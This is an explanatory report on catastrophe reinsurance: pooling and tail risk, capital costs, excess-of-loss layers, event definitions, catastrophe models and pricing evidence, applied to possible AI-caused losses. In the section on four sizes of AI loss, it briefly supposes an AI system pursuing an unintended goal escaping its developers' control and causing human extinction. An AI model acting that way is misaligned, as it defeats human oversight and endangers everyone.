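# Catastrophe reinsurance and insurance as a hedge against extreme risks from advanced AI

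## Insurance, reinsurance and extreme losses

Catastrophe reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy against rare events, such as hurricanes and earthquakes, that bring claims on many of their policies at once. Its most common modern form dates from about 1906. Insurers, AI companies and researchers are now asking whether it, or something similar, could also pay for extreme losses from artificial intelligence. The answer depends on why insurance works for ordinary losses.

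### Why pooling works, and when it fails

An insurer promises to pay for a specified loss in exchange for a premium. The buyer swaps a large uncertain cost for a small certain one. The insurer can afford this because it makes the same promise to many people.

InsuranceNewsNet's *How do property and casualty insurers manage risk?* uses the example of 100,000 drivers. If each has a 5% chance of a $10,000 accident in a given year, the expected loss, or average yearly payout, is $500 per driver and $50 million for the pool. No one can tell which drivers will crash, but if the accidents are independent, the total varies little from year to year. The number of accidents will typically fall within about 70 of the expected 5,000, and a year that costs 5% more than the average should come less than once in a thousand years. The insurer can therefore charge each driver a little over $500 and pay its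 staff out of the difference, with little risk of a large loss.

An insurer might instead cover 100,000 houses on one stretch of coast, each with a 1% chance a year of $50,000 in storm damage. The expected loss is again $500 a house and $50 million in all. But if one hurricane does all the damage, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $5 billion in the remaining year, a hundred years of premiums. Selling more policies on the same coast only increases that loss. *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms* uses the same example to show that more houses in Florida or California do not diversify a pool if one hurricane or earthquake will damage them all. Insurers call this accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces claims on many policies at once.

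Whether losses are independent and predictable matters more to insurers than their total size. Hurricane Katrina cost insurers about $60 billion, and American car insurers paid out $114 billion in claims in 2005, the year it struck, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Disaster zone*. The car claims were nearly twice as large but did not threaten insurers, because they came as millions of small, unrelated claims that premiums had already allowed for.

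The coastal insurer's problem is tail risk, the risk of a rare loss far larger than the usual ones. (The "tail" is the far end of a graph of possible losses, where the worst years lie.) Resources' *Are Catastrophes Insurable* describes some ways a tail can be worse than it looks. The tail can be "fat", meaning that a 1-in-20-year event is much worse than a 1-in-10-year event. One severe loss can also cause another, as when an earthquake starts fires. And correlations too small to notice between any two policies can add up to a large loss across thousands of them.

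When losses have fat tails, diversifying can increase an insurer's risk. Jaffee, in *Commentary*, a 2006 reply to a paper by the economist David Cummins, points out that an insurer may be in more danger holding half of each of two catastrophic risks than holding the whole of one. Half the loss from either catastrophe would be enough to ruin the insurer, and either could happen. This is an extreme case that requires a very heavy-tailed distribution, but where it holds, an insurer may sensibly prefer to take no catastrophe risk at all.

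### What capital is for, and why insurers buy insurance

Premiums cover the expected loss. Capital, the money that an insurer's owners have put in or left in the business, covers losses above that. Cummins worked out how much capital an insurer needs. As Jaffee summarises the result, the capital needed per policy shrinks towards zero as a pool of independent risks grows, but if the risks are correlated, each policy always needs some capital, however many the insurer sells.

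Catastrophe cover is expensive because investors expect a return on the capital behind it. The coastal insurer collects $50 million and may owe $5 billion, so it needs another $4.95 billion in capital. The insurance broker Aon estimates in *Reinsurance Market Dynamics* (2026) that investors in reinsurers want 8 to 10% a year on their money. The capital can earn close to 4% in ordinary investments, so policyholders must pay the remaining 4 to 6%, or $200 to $300 million a year. Each household would then pay $2,000 to $3,000 for the capital on top of $500 for the expected loss, and many would go without cover.

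Reinsurance lowers the price of catastrophe cover. The Chicago Fed's *Do Insurers in Catastrophe-Prone Regions Buy Enough Reinsurance?* (2016) explains that insurers protect themselves from catastrophe by buying insurance, just as people do. The buyer is called the cedent and the seller the reinsurer. Suppose that ten such coastal insurers, in parts of the world with unrelated weather, buy cover from one reinsurer with $5 billion in capital. Two of the storms will strike in the same year only about once in 230 years. The same $5 billion can therefore back all ten insurers, and the cost of that capital per house falls to a tenth, $200 or $300. Real contracts divide the loss into layers, and the industry quotes the price of each layer as a share of the most it can pay, called the rate on line.

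A reinsurer can pass part of its own risk to other reinsurers or to investors, which is called retrocession. Risk can therefore move from the policyholder to the insurer, then to the reinsurer, and then to whoever sells the retrocession. Each transfer spreads the loss more widely but creates no money to pay for it, so whoever ends up with the risk must have capital to lose.

The saving also depends on the ten storms having nothing to do with each other. Distance takes care of that for weather, but it does much less for software. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three companies provide the AI models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a defect at one of them could reach thousands of policyholders on every continent at the same time. (The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the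 AI insurance business, and the other authors include people from insurers, universities and AI companies.)

### How much money there is

Aon estimated the capital of the world's reinsurers at $790 billion on 31 March 2026. The reinsurers' own equity made up $649 billion, and the other $141 billion was "third-party" capital, which outside investors commit to particular contracts, funds or catastrophe bonds (bonds whose buyers lose their money if a defined disaster occurs). The total had reached $800 billion by 30 June, Aon's head of market analysis said at a briefing covered in Artemis' *Reinsurance capital grows, ILS investor base broadens = more savings to come* (2026). Jimenez-Sanchez (2026) put third-party capital at $144.5 billion on that date in *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*.

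Aon put reinsurance capital at $785 billion for 2025, but another broker, Gallagher Re, put it at $648 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Reinsurers face pricing pressure after capital climbs to $648 billion*. The two brokers agree almost exactly on the outside investors' money, at $135 billion and $136 billion, so the gap must lie in traditional capital, presumably because they count different companies' equity. The total also moves with financial markets. In Aon's series, it fell from $675 billion in 2021 to $575 billion in 2022, when rising interest rates cut the value of the bonds that reinsurers own.

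Reinsurers' $800 billion in capital is about seven times the $114 billion that catastrophes have cost in an average recent year, by Aon's figures. But that capital backs every reinsurance contract in the world, covering earthquakes, car crashes and lawsuits as well as storms, and reinsurers will risk only a small part of it on any one cause. A slide in the National Academies' *Introduction to Natural Catastrophe Reinsurance* (2025) puts the cost of a worst-case hurricane at $750 billion, with a question mark. That would be roughly ten times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and about equal to the industry's total capital at the time.

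The same slide lists about $80 trillion of institutional capital, the money of pension funds and similar large investors. This is a hundred times the capital of the reinsurers, and only about $100 billion of it is in reinsurance funds. In principle, then, the world could insure far larger catastrophe losses than it does. Jaffee notes that, in basic finance theory, this poses no special difficulty. Hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, and if thousands of investors each hold a small share of the risk, none of them loses much when one strikes.

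Insurance managers have tended to disagree. Edward Liddy, president of the American insurer Allstate, argued just after Hurricane Katrina that the industry exists to cover frequent, low-cost events and that rare, very costly ones are the federal government's job. Jaffee suspects a conflict of interest, because a shareholder with many other holdings can absorb the loss when one insurer goes bankrupt, while the manager who bankrupted it loses a job and a reputation. The exceptions Jaffee cites are consistent with this. Warren Buffett's companies, which pledged several billion dollars to California's earthquake insurer in 1996, and Lloyd's of London both have less separation between managers and owners.

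### Insurance, hedging and speculation

*Catastrophe Futures Financial Markets for Unknown Risks* (1999) contrasts pooling risks with using securities markets, where people trade assets that gain value when something else loses value. Pooling requires a known loss rate and independent losses, but trading doesn't, so in principle it can handle risks that nobody knows how to price.

A homeowner who pays $500 a year to have repairs covered after a fire has bought insurance. A hedge is a position that pays in the circumstances where its holder would otherwise lose money. For example, an airline can hedge against higher fuel costs by buying oil futures, contracts that gain value when the price of oil rises. A trader who owns no aircraft and buys the same futures, expecting the price to rise, is speculating. The futures reduce the airline's risk because they offset its fuel costs, but they increase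 the trader's risk because the trader has no such costs to offset.

A hedge also needs a counterparty who can pay when the loss occurs. An airline hedging against rising fuel prices can find one easily, because oil producers earn more when oil prices rise. It is much harder to think of anyone who would profit when an AI system severely damages a power grid.

### Four sizes of AI loss

A transformative technology changes how a whole economy produces and works, as steam power and electricity did. Insurers have already dealt with several. When electric wiring brought new fire hazards, American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test equipment and set standards for it. Advanced AI may well be the next transformative technology, especially if it becomes artificial general intelligence, which Trout and colleagues define as a hypothetical system that matches or surpasses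 people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. The risk to insurers is different, though, because a faulty AI model can be in use at thousands of companies at once, while a faulty boiler blew up only one factory.

Losses from advanced AI could vary so much in size that "catastrophic AI risk" is close to useless as a single category. Insurers call losses catastrophic from some hundreds of millions of dollars upwards, while people in AI policy often mean losses thousands of times larger. It helps to separate losses into four sizes.

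If a leading AI company shipped a faulty update, AI agents used by several thousand businesses (programs that act with little human oversight) might place wrong orders and delete records for two days, causing $20 billion in damage. Incidents that did not involve AI have already caused losses near this size. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) puts the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 at roughly $10 billion worldwide and the CrowdStrike software outage of 2024 at some tens of billions. Trout and colleagues judge that catastrophes in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers but remain within their capacity.

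**A loss beyond the industry's capital.** If a small group used an AI model to design a pathogen and released it, the losses could exceed the capital of the world's reinsurers, which totals $800 billion. Trout cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. An outbreak a tenth as costly would cause $1.6 trillion in losses, twice that capital. Private cover would run out long before losses reached $800 billion, because the same capital backs many other policies. Trout and colleagues call losses of hundreds of billions of dollars or more societal-scale, and they expect governments to supply most of the cover. The boundary between these losses and the next size down is blurry and shifts with how much risk reinsurers are willing to take.

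**An economy-wide loss of income or asset value** can happen without anything breaking. Investors might decide that AI companies will never earn back what they have spent, and share prices could collapse. By one estimate that Trout and colleagues cite, the top AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the returns of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A fall of 10% in the world's $80 trillion of institutional capital would destroy $8 trillion, ten times the capital of the reinsurers. Most of those who lost money would not be insured against the loss. Insurers would lose money too, since they keep their own reserves in bonds and shares, and the argument that catastrophes have little to do with the stock market would fail when they needed it to hold. The loss could also fall on wages, if AI worked so well that millions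 of people could no longer find work at their old pay.

Indirect economic losses can turn a smaller disaster into one of this size. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money. Lost lives and property made up $56 billion of that, and most of the rest came from consumer fear and disrupted business. Trout and colleagues think that an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. Their estimate relies on models of large cyberattacks, so it is better read as an order of magnitude than as a forecast.

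**Human extinction.** Some experts take seriously the possibility that an AI system pursuing a goal its developers did not intend could escape their control and kill everyone in the process. Unlike the $8 trillion case, extinction would leave no one to pay a claim or receive one. Trout and colleagues say that no institution can insure it, but that covering lesser risks that tend to accompany it may help to control them.

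For each size of loss, one question is who can bear it, and another is who could gain from it or at least be protected against it. These may be different people. A reinsurer that pays its share of a $20 billion loss and has money left may earn the money back if frightened customers will pay more for cover the following year. If AI pushes wages down, insurers may owe nothing, but a worker who had bought shares in AI companies would be partly protected. Even a well-designed contract could not protect a person against extinction, because they would not be alive to collect on it.

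## How a catastrophe reinsurance contract works

A catastrophe reinsurance contract, which usually lasts one year, determines what the reinsurer owes after a disaster. It specifies which losses count and the levels of loss at which the reinsurer's payments start and stop.

### Sharing every loss or only the large ones

A proportional contract splits premiums and losses in the same ratio. *Basics of Reinsurance Pricing* (Clark, 1996) describes the simplest kind, the quota share. The reinsurer might take half the premiums on a group of policies and pay half of every claim on them. It also pays the cedent a commission towards the cost of selling and running the policies. In a surplus share, the ratio depends on the insured value of each property. If the cedent keeps up to $100,000 of each risk, the reinsurer takes 80% of the premium on a $500,000 building and pays 80% of every claim on it, however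 small, but it takes no share of a $50,000 cottage.

Proportional cover gives an insurer little protection against a catastrophe. With a 50% quota share, the coastal insurer that owed $5 billion after one hurricane would still owe $2.5 billion, and it would have given up half its premiums. Under an excess-of-loss contract, a form that dates from about 1906, the cedent bears losses up to the attachment point and the reinsurer pays the rest, up to a limit.

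Reinsurers sell both kinds as either treaties or facultative cover, according to MyNewMarkets' *Pro Rata vs. Excess of Loss Reinsurance*. A treaty covers every policy of an agreed type, including those the cedent has not yet sold. Facultative cover is for a single risk, such as one power station, which the reinsurer examines and may refuse. Catastrophe reinsurance is normally an excess-of-loss treaty, because a hurricane can damage thousands of buildings, too many to negotiate cover for individually. It usually applies to the loss the cedent has left after its other reinsurance has paid.

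### One layer, step by step

Suppose that an insurer buys a layer that pays up to $300 million above $200 million. If X is the cedent's loss from an event, A the attachment point and L the limit, the reinsurer pays

min(max(X − A, 0), L).

The inner part is the loss above the attachment point, or zero if the loss doesn't reach it. The outer part caps the payment at the limit. For a $400 million loss, X − A is $200 million and the reinsurer pays all of it. For a $900 million loss, X − A is $700 million, but the reinsurer pays only $300 million and the cedent bears the remaining $400 million.

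At a rate on line of 10%, the premium is $30 million. The industry also calls this a ten-year payback, because ten years of premiums would cover one full loss. Clark writes that this was the most common way to price a layer before catastrophe models existed. It helps to rank layers, but it doesn't measure how often a full loss will happen.

The $400 million event uses up $200 million of the limit and leaves $100 million for the next storm. Catastrophe treaties allow the cedent to restore the limit, usually once or a few times, for an extra charge called the reinstatement premium. If the charge is pro rata, the cedent pays the original price for each dollar restored, which here is two-thirds of $30 million, or $20 million. Few treaties reduce the charge when less of the year remains, because some catastrophes are seasonal. When a Florida insurer restores its limit in August, more than half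 the calendar year has passed, but most of the dangerous months are still ahead.

These are the results for events of four sizes, in millions of dollars, leaving aside the original premium:

| Loss from the event | Reinsurer pays | Reinstatement premium | Cost left with the cedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| 400 | 200 | 20 | 220 |
| 500 | 300 | 30 | 230 |
| 900 | 300 | 30 | 630 |

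With one reinstatement, the reinsurer owes at most $600 million in the year, whether two losses each use the full layer or four each use half of it.

In practice, the cedent also keeps a share of the layer itself, typically 5 to 20% according to *The Market for Catastrophe Risk* (Froot, 1999). In an example in Verisk's *Analyzing Reinsurance Contracts*, the reinsurer pays 90% of a $300 million layer, so the cedent recovers $270 million if the whole layer is lost. This share is meant to give the cedent a reason to keep managing its risks carefully once a loss has passed the attachment point.

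### What counts as one event

The formula applies to one event at a time, so the payout can depend on the number of events as well as the total damage. Suppose two wildfires each cost the cedent $250 million. If they count as one event of $500 million, the reinsurer pays $300 million. If they count as two, it pays $50 million for each, or $100 million in all. But if the fires cost $450 million each, the reinsurer pays $500 million for two events and only $300 million for one.

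The Californian insurer Mercury General had to choose whether to treat the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 as one event or two. Its treaty allowed it to combine events within 150 miles of each other, Carrier Management (2025) reported. It could also count them separately if Property Claims Services, which designates catastrophes for the American insurance industry, did the same, and that firm counted the Palisades and Eaton fires separately. Treating them as two events would have given Mercury up to $1,290 million of cover for one fire and $1,238 million for the other, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Mercury Insurance has paid out $80M to wildfire victims, has 'sufficient liquidity'*. But Mercury would have borne the first $150 million of losses from each fire and paid up to $101 million in reinstatement premium. Insurance Business' *Mercury General doubles Q4 profit after California wildfires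 exhaust reinsurance tower* reports that Mercury later exhausted its limits and paid the $101 million.

Storms and floods can last for days, so treaties also contain an hours clause, which limits one event to the losses within a set number of consecutive hours. Verisk's *Modeling Fundamental Accounting for the Hours Clause* gives typical periods of 24 hours for a tornado, 72 for a windstorm, and 168 for a flood in the United States or 504 in Europe. Reinsurers have used these clauses since the 1940s. Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers, tried to reduce its reliance on them by defining an event more exactly, according to Business Insurance's *Reinsurer seeks more precise event definition* (2001). Treaty wordings collected in Law Insider's *Common use of Loss Occurrence Clause in Contracts* let the cedent divide a long disaster into several events, as long as the periods do not overlap.

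The Covid-19 pandemic led to a dispute over both definitions in an English court. The insurer Covéa had paid children's nurseries for income they lost when the government closed them from 20 March to July 2020. Its treaty covered losses above £10 million from any "one catastrophe", with a limit of 168 hours. According to 4 Pump Court's *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance* (2024), the reinsurers argued that a catastrophe has to be sudden and violent and cause physical damage. They also argued that, at most, they owed for income lost in the first 168 hours.

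The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments in September 2024. It held that the outbreak could count as a catastrophe, and that each nursery's loss occurred when its closure began, even though the nursery lost the income over months. So for a nursery losing £1,000 a day for 100 days, the covered loss was £100,000, not £7,000. The court noted that on the reinsurers' reading the treaty would hardly ever have paid, because a week of lost income would rarely exceed £10 million.

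A faulty AI model could cause the same kind of dispute. If several thousand businesses installed it over three weeks, a cedent might need to combine all their losses to reach its attachment point. The Covéa ruling would let the cedent combine losses from businesses that the fault first struck in the same week, however long those losses continued, but would not let it add losses from a business first struck two weeks later.

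### Exclusions, yearly totals and the one-year term

Treaties also exclude whole types of loss. In the 1997 programme of USAA, an American insurer that serves military officers and their families, some layers excluded cars, and one of those also excluded California. The top layer covered only hurricanes of Category 3 or above in 20 states and the District of Columbia. An excluded danger can still lead to claims. Clark warns that an insurer that sells no earthquake cover may have to pay for the fires that follow an earthquake.

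Some cedents worry more about a run of moderate events than about one huge one. Four storms of $180 million each would cost the cedent in the example $720 million, but none would be large enough to reach its layer. Aggregate catastrophe cover, described in Insurance Business' *Aggregate excess of loss reinsurance*, pays when the year's total catastrophe losses exceed an attachment point.

The one-year term lets a reinsurer raise its price or add an exclusion soon after it learns of a new danger, and a cedent has no guarantee of cover at any price the following year. Many contracts renew on 1 January. Artemis' *Property catastrophe rates fall 12% globally, in the US and APAC* reports that rates on line fell by 12% worldwide at the 2026 renewal, on an index kept by the broker Guy Carpenter. That left them 19% below their 2024 peak but 38% above their 2017 low.

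A one-year treaty can expose a reinsurer to losses for more than a year, however. Some treaties cover losses that occur during the year, while others cover policies that the cedent sells during the year, even if the loss comes later. Clark shows how the second kind can make a reinsurer pay twice for the same event. If a storm strikes in March 1995, some of the damaged houses have policies from July 1994 and others from January 1995, so the reinsurer may owe a full $10 million under both the 1994 treaty and the 1995 treaty.

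Many in the industry also expect the cedent and reinsurer to keep doing business after the contract ends. A cedent that has made a large claim will often stay with the same reinsurer and pay higher premiums for some years. To the extent that these premiums repay the claim, catastrophe reinsurance works like a loan and transfers less risk than the contract suggests. Froot doubts that this custom could survive much competition, since the contract doesn't stop the cedent from switching to a cheaper reinsurer.

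### How catastrophe models work

To compare a price of $30 million with the risk, the reinsurer needs the probability of each possible loss. The last century had too few severe hurricanes to estimate these probabilities from, so modelling firms simulate thousands more.

The hazard part of the model generates possible disasters. For hurricanes, it might produce 10,000 versions of next year, each with its own storms, tracks and wind speeds. The exposure part lists the location, value and construction of each building the cedent insures. The vulnerability part estimates the damage the wind does to each building. If a simulated 120-mile-an-hour gust hits a wooden house worth $400,000, the model might put the repairs at 15% of the house's value, or $60,000. The financial part then applies the terms of the policy, so with an $8,000 deductible the cedent owes $52,000. The model adds up what the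 cedent owes on all the houses in the storm's path and subtracts what other reinsurance would pay to get X, the cedent's loss from that event.

Sorting the simulated years by loss gives an exceedance curve, which shows the yearly probability of a loss at or above each size. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 years contain an event above $200 million, and 200 of those contain one above $500 million. The reinsurer then has a 5% chance of paying something in a given year and a 2% chance of paying the full $300 million limit. Full payments in the 200 worst years total $60 billion. In the other 300 years, the loss falls inside the layer. If the payments in those years average half the limit, they add $45 billion. Dividing the total of $105 billion by 10,000 years gives an expected loss of $10.5 million a year, or 3.5% of the limit.

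The 3.5% is the midpoint between 5% and 2%. This shortcut tends to slightly overestimate the expected loss, because losses that only just enter a layer are more common than losses that nearly fill it. For the top layer of USAA's 1997 programme, the modelling firm AIR estimated a 0.97% chance that losses would reach the layer and a 0.39% chance that they would exhaust it. The midpoint is 0.68%, compared with AIR's expected loss estimate of 0.63%.

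Such figures can change when the model is revised. By 1999, AIR's estimate for nearly the same USAA layer had fallen from 0.63% to 0.44%, although USAA was insuring slightly more property. Froot traces the fall to revisions of the model, including its treatment of the friction between wind and land. No major hurricane had struck in the meantime, and Froot wonders whether AIR would have made the same revisions if one had. Models also leave out some things that affect losses. Modellers have to make an allowance for the higher prices builders charge after widespread damage, and according to Verisk, models often omit the hours clause.

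Modelling firms are now using AI to improve their products. Mixides (2026) reports in *AI reshaping cat modelling as re/insurers seek more current risk insight* that the firm KCC trains machine-learning systems on tens of thousands of radar images labelled by meteorologists, and expects to update its models in days instead of months. KCC sells these models, so it has a commercial interest in presenting them favourably. Faster updates should help most with hail and wildfire, which happen often enough for modellers to check the results against real claims. Even with faster updates, modellers can make few such checks for a 1-in-200-year hurricane.

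### The 1-in-200-year standard

European Union law uses a point on a curve of this kind to decide how much capital an insurer must hold. EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* reproduces the rule, which sets the requirement at the "Value-at-Risk" of the insurer's own funds at 99.5% confidence over one year. The insurer therefore needs enough capital to absorb its losses in all but the worst 0.5% of years, or one year in 200. The calculation covers every quantifiable risk, including investments and catastrophes.

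This gives insurers a reason to buy reinsurance even when it costs several times the expected loss. Suppose the cedent's 1-in-200-year event costs $900 million, and ignore its other risks. The layer pays $300 million of that, so the cedent needs about $300 million less capital. The cover costs $30 million a year and pays out $10.5 million a year on average, so its net cost is $19.5 million a year, or 6.5% of the capital the cedent no longer needs. That is slightly more than the 4 to 6% above ordinary returns that reinsurers' investors want, based on Aon's figures. The layer therefore makes sense for an insurer that finds it harder to raise capital than a reinsurer does, as a small regional company probably would.

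The standard does not account for how large losses might be in the remaining 0.5% of years. An insurer whose only risk was a 1-in-300 annual chance of losing $5 billion would need no capital for it under this standard, because it would have no loss in more than 99.5% of years.

### Why the price exceeds the expected loss

The reinsurer in the example charges $30 million for an expected loss of $10.5 million, nearly three times as much. Expenses account for part of the gap. Clark describes a traditional allowance of 20% of the premium on excess-of-loss treaties, which would be $6 million here and would leave $13.5 million of the gap.

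Most of the remainder pays for capital. The reinsurer may owe $300 million, and the premium supplies only $30 million of it. If the reinsurer keeps the other $270 million ready, its investors want 4 to 6% a year on top of what that money earns in ordinary investments. At 5%, this takes $13.5 million.

The same capital can back several unrelated risks, so how much capital a new contract needs depends on how its losses correlate with those on the reinsurer's other contracts. If a reinsurer already covers Florida, another Florida layer may add nearly its whole limit to the worst loss the reinsurer could suffer, while a Japanese earthquake layer adds much less. When Froot wrote, reinsurers often accounted for correlation crudely. One might decide to risk up to $100 million on Florida without working out how its losses there would coincide with those in North Carolina.

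The investors who set the price of catastrophe risk often own little else. Tomunen (2021) notes that specialist funds hold the majority of catastrophe bonds. The returns of specialist fund managers have a correlation of 0.87 with those of the catastrophe bond market, where 1 would mean that they moved exactly together. A hurricane can wipe out a year's profit for these funds, so they charge more to bear the risk than a large investor, such as a pension fund, would if it held only a little of each risk.

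Uncertainty about the model can raise the price further. Suppose the reinsurer thinks the expected loss is equally likely to be 3.5% of the limit, as the model shows, or twice that. Its best estimate is then 5.25%, or $15.75 million. Froot argues that once an estimate is unbiased, the remaining doubt should not affect the price. This holds for an investor with a small stake, but less well for a reinsurer with fifty hurricane layers. If the model understates how often hurricanes strike, it understates the expected loss on all fifty, and selling more layers makes the total error larger. Reinsurers also cannot limit themselves to risks they can price exactly. Clark points out that a cedent with past losses regular enough for that would prefer to keep the risk and save the premium.

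### What Froot found about prices

Kenneth Froot, an economist at Harvard Business School, compared prices with expected losses in some large contracts of the 1990s and then in a sample of more than 4,000 layers. In 1997, USAA bought the top layer of its reinsurance from Residential Re, a company created for the purpose, which raised the money by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors received 5.76% a year above a standard interest rate, which was 9.1 times the expected loss of 0.63%.

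In 1996, National Indemnity, part of Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, sold California's earthquake insurer $1.05 billion of cover over four years. The annual premium averaged 10.75% of the limit, and a modelling firm estimated the yearly chance of a claim at 1.7%, which gives a multiple of 6.3. This calculation treats every claim as a claim for the full limit, so it understates the multiple if some claims would be partial. In the worked example, the same shortcut gives a multiple of two instead of nearly three. Net of premiums, Berkshire risked losing about $600 million for a 93.4% chance of making about $400 million. When it announced the deal, its market value rose by almost $300 million more than general share price movements would explain.

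At the time, multiples across the market were close to the Californian contract's, and they were highest for the layers least likely to pay. Prices were high in those years, having risen after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. In the early 1980s, a multiple of five would have looked high, according to Froot's introduction to *The Financing of Catastrophe Risk* (1999).

Investors can earn much the same return at a multiple of 9.1 as at a multiple of three. Residential Re paid its investors 5.76% a year. Subtracting the expected loss of 0.63% leaves about 5.1% a year on the money they put at risk, close to the 5% that the reinsurer earns in the worked example. If the seller must keep the full limit ready, a dollar of limit needs about as much capital in a remote layer as in a likely one, but the remote layer has a much smaller expected loss. That alone would push multiples up towards the top of a programme.

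It is harder to explain why well-diversified investors should want an extra 5% for a risk that has so little to do with the stock market. A biased model is one possible explanation, but AIR would have had to understate the danger ninefold for the Residential Re price to be fair.

### Why insurers leave the largest losses uncovered

Froot also found that insurers bought the least cover where they seemed to need it most. The sample covered 1970 to 1998 and came from contracts that Guy Carpenter arranged. Froot compared companies of different sizes by using their market shares to convert each layer into a range of industry-wide losses. For an insurer with a tenth of the market, a layer covering $100 million of losses above $150 million corresponded to industry losses between $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion.

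Insurers kept a small initial loss, and reinsurance at first covered a large part of each additional dollar. That share was below 30% by the time an event cost the industry $8 billion. An event of that size had about a 9% chance of happening in any year, so it was not extreme. The introduction to *The Financing of Catastrophe Risk* puts the 30% threshold at $5 billion. The true share was probably smaller, since the sample left out insurers that bought no reinsurance.

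Theory predicts the opposite. In the model of corporate hedging that Froot uses, an extra dollar is worth more to a company the less money it has left. An insurer can absorb a small loss from its own funds, but after a huge one it has to turn away good business or raise money on poor terms. If reinsurers charged a fair price for every layer, an insurer with a limited budget should therefore cover the largest losses first, with no upper limit, and use whatever was left to lower the attachment point.

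But reinsurers do not charge a fair price for every layer. If the top layer of a programme costs nine times its expected loss and a lower layer costs three times, an insurer may sensibly choose the lower one. The insurer's owners also gain less from cover at the top than the theory assumes, because they can lose no more than the capital they have put in. Suppose the cedent in the example has $600 million of capital. A $900 million event would leave it with costs of $630 million and ruin it. If the event cost $2 billion instead, the extra loss would fall on policyholders and on the state funds that pay failed insurers' claims.

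Froot tests eight explanations for the high prices and missing cover, and finds a shortage of capital and the market power of reinsurers the most convincing. Buffett told shareholders in 1996 that Berkshire's advantage was offering far larger cover than anyone else did. Size would be no advantage if rivals could raise capital freely. Prices after Hurricane Andrew also point to a shortage of capital. Prices for insurers with no business in the southeastern United States rose about four-fifths as much as prices for the five insurers most exposed there, although the hurricane had barely changed the risks of insurers outside the region. Froot and O'Connell's *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance* (1999) likewise finds that the supply of capital explains prices better than changes in expected losses do.

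The evidence for market power is weaker. Prices fell steeply in 1998, although reinsurers had added little capital and catastrophe bonds made up at most a few per cent of the market. Froot suggests that the mere prospect of competition led reinsurers to charge less. But at least six large reinsurers had started up in Bermuda in the 1990s with more than $7 billion between them, so the existing companies can't have been very effective at keeping rivals out.

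Ordinary expenses are too small to explain the prices. Even if brokers and bankers had taken 10% of the premium on the Californian contract, removing their fees would have lowered the multiple by only about 0.6. Careless behaviour by cedents doesn't explain the prices either, because it should make the lowest layers the most overpriced, and the highest layers have the highest multiples.

Weak demand probably explains some of the missing cover. The federal government had spent an average of $8 billion a year on disaster assistance since the late 1970s, far more than reinsurers lost on American catastrophes in an average year. Froot argues that the government cannot credibly promise to stop, because the political pressure to help after a disaster is overwhelming. A company or household that expects this help has less reason to buy insurance, and its insurer then has less risk to reinsure.

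## Prices after a disaster, and who gains

Reinsurers usually charge more after a large disaster. The industry calls a period when cover is scarce and expensive a hard market, a period when it is plentiful and cheap a soft market, and the swing between them the underwriting cycle. In principle, an insurer could gain overall from a catastrophe if the extra premiums in the following years exceeded the claims it had paid. Whether it does depends partly on why prices rise, because some causes increase the insurer's profit while others increase only its risk.

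### Three reasons for prices to rise

One explanation for higher prices after a disaster is that reinsurers have lost capital. Suppose they have $5 billion and hold a dollar of capital for every dollar of cover they sell. If a hurricane costs them $1 billion, they can sell only $4 billion of cover the next year, and prices rise until customers buy a fifth less.

New investors could end the shortage by putting in the missing $1 billion, so this explanation works only if something holds them back. *Catastrophic Events, Parameter Uncertainty and the Breakdown of Implicit Long-Term Contracting* (Cummins and Lewis, 2002) describes a model by Winter (1994) that points to the "round trip" cost of paying dividends in good years and raising the money again after a bad one. Outside investors also know less than managers about how much a company still owes on its claims, so they want a higher return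 to make up for the uncertainty. Gron and Lucas (1995), cited in *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance*, found that insurers raise little money from new securities when their net worth has fallen, which suggests that they find it expensive to do so.

Reinsurers can also learn from a disaster that the risk was larger than they thought. Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in August 1992, did far more damage to houses in the town of Homestead than some insurers had expected from winds of that strength. The layer in the last section costs $30 million a year and has an expected loss of $10.5 million. If the reinsurer concludes after a hurricane that the expected loss is really $15 million and raises the premium to $34.5 million, the customer pays 15% more but the reinsurer's expected profit stays the same.

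The remaining possible cause of higher prices is higher demand. Homeowners who find out that they are underinsured buy more cover, and their insurers then buy more reinsurance. This increases the amount of cover sold, whereas a loss of capital reduces it.

### Telling the explanations apart

Gron (1994) found that changes in the supply of capital drive the cycle in insurers' profits, but had to assume that market-wide demand did not shift. In *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance*, Froot and O'Connell found a way to compare the effects of lost capital and revised estimates of risk. They used the American catastrophe contracts that the broker Guy Carpenter arranged between 1970 and 1994. They measured price as the premium per dollar of expected loss, and quantity as the expected loss that insurers passed on to reinsurers. They estimated expected loss by running each contract through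 1,250 simulated years of storms, fires and earthquakes.

Their test uses prices in places that a disaster did not hit. After a winter freeze in New England, reinsurers may learn that freezes there are worse than they believed, but they learn very little about earthquakes in California. If revised estimates drive prices, cover should become more expensive in New England but not in California. If lost capital drives prices, cover should become more expensive in both places, because the same capital backs both.

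One study found that a $10 billion loss in one region raised the price of all contracts by about 19% over the next year. An insurer with the entire market in the stricken region would pay only about 4% more than one with no business there. Other versions of the calculation gave a general price rise of up to 40%. The quantity of reinsurance fell by 5% to 16%, so higher demand can't have been the main cause of the price rise.

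The test's weak point is its assumption that people learn nothing about other dangers from a disaster. Cummins and Lewis report that after Andrew the industry raised its estimates for all natural disasters, including those unrelated to wind. Californian contracts may therefore have become more expensive partly because reinsurers thought California was riskier. The fall in quantity is also inconclusive, because an insurer that now expects more storms may raise its attachment point to keep its reinsurer's risk the same. Judged by the old estimates, it would appear to be buying less.

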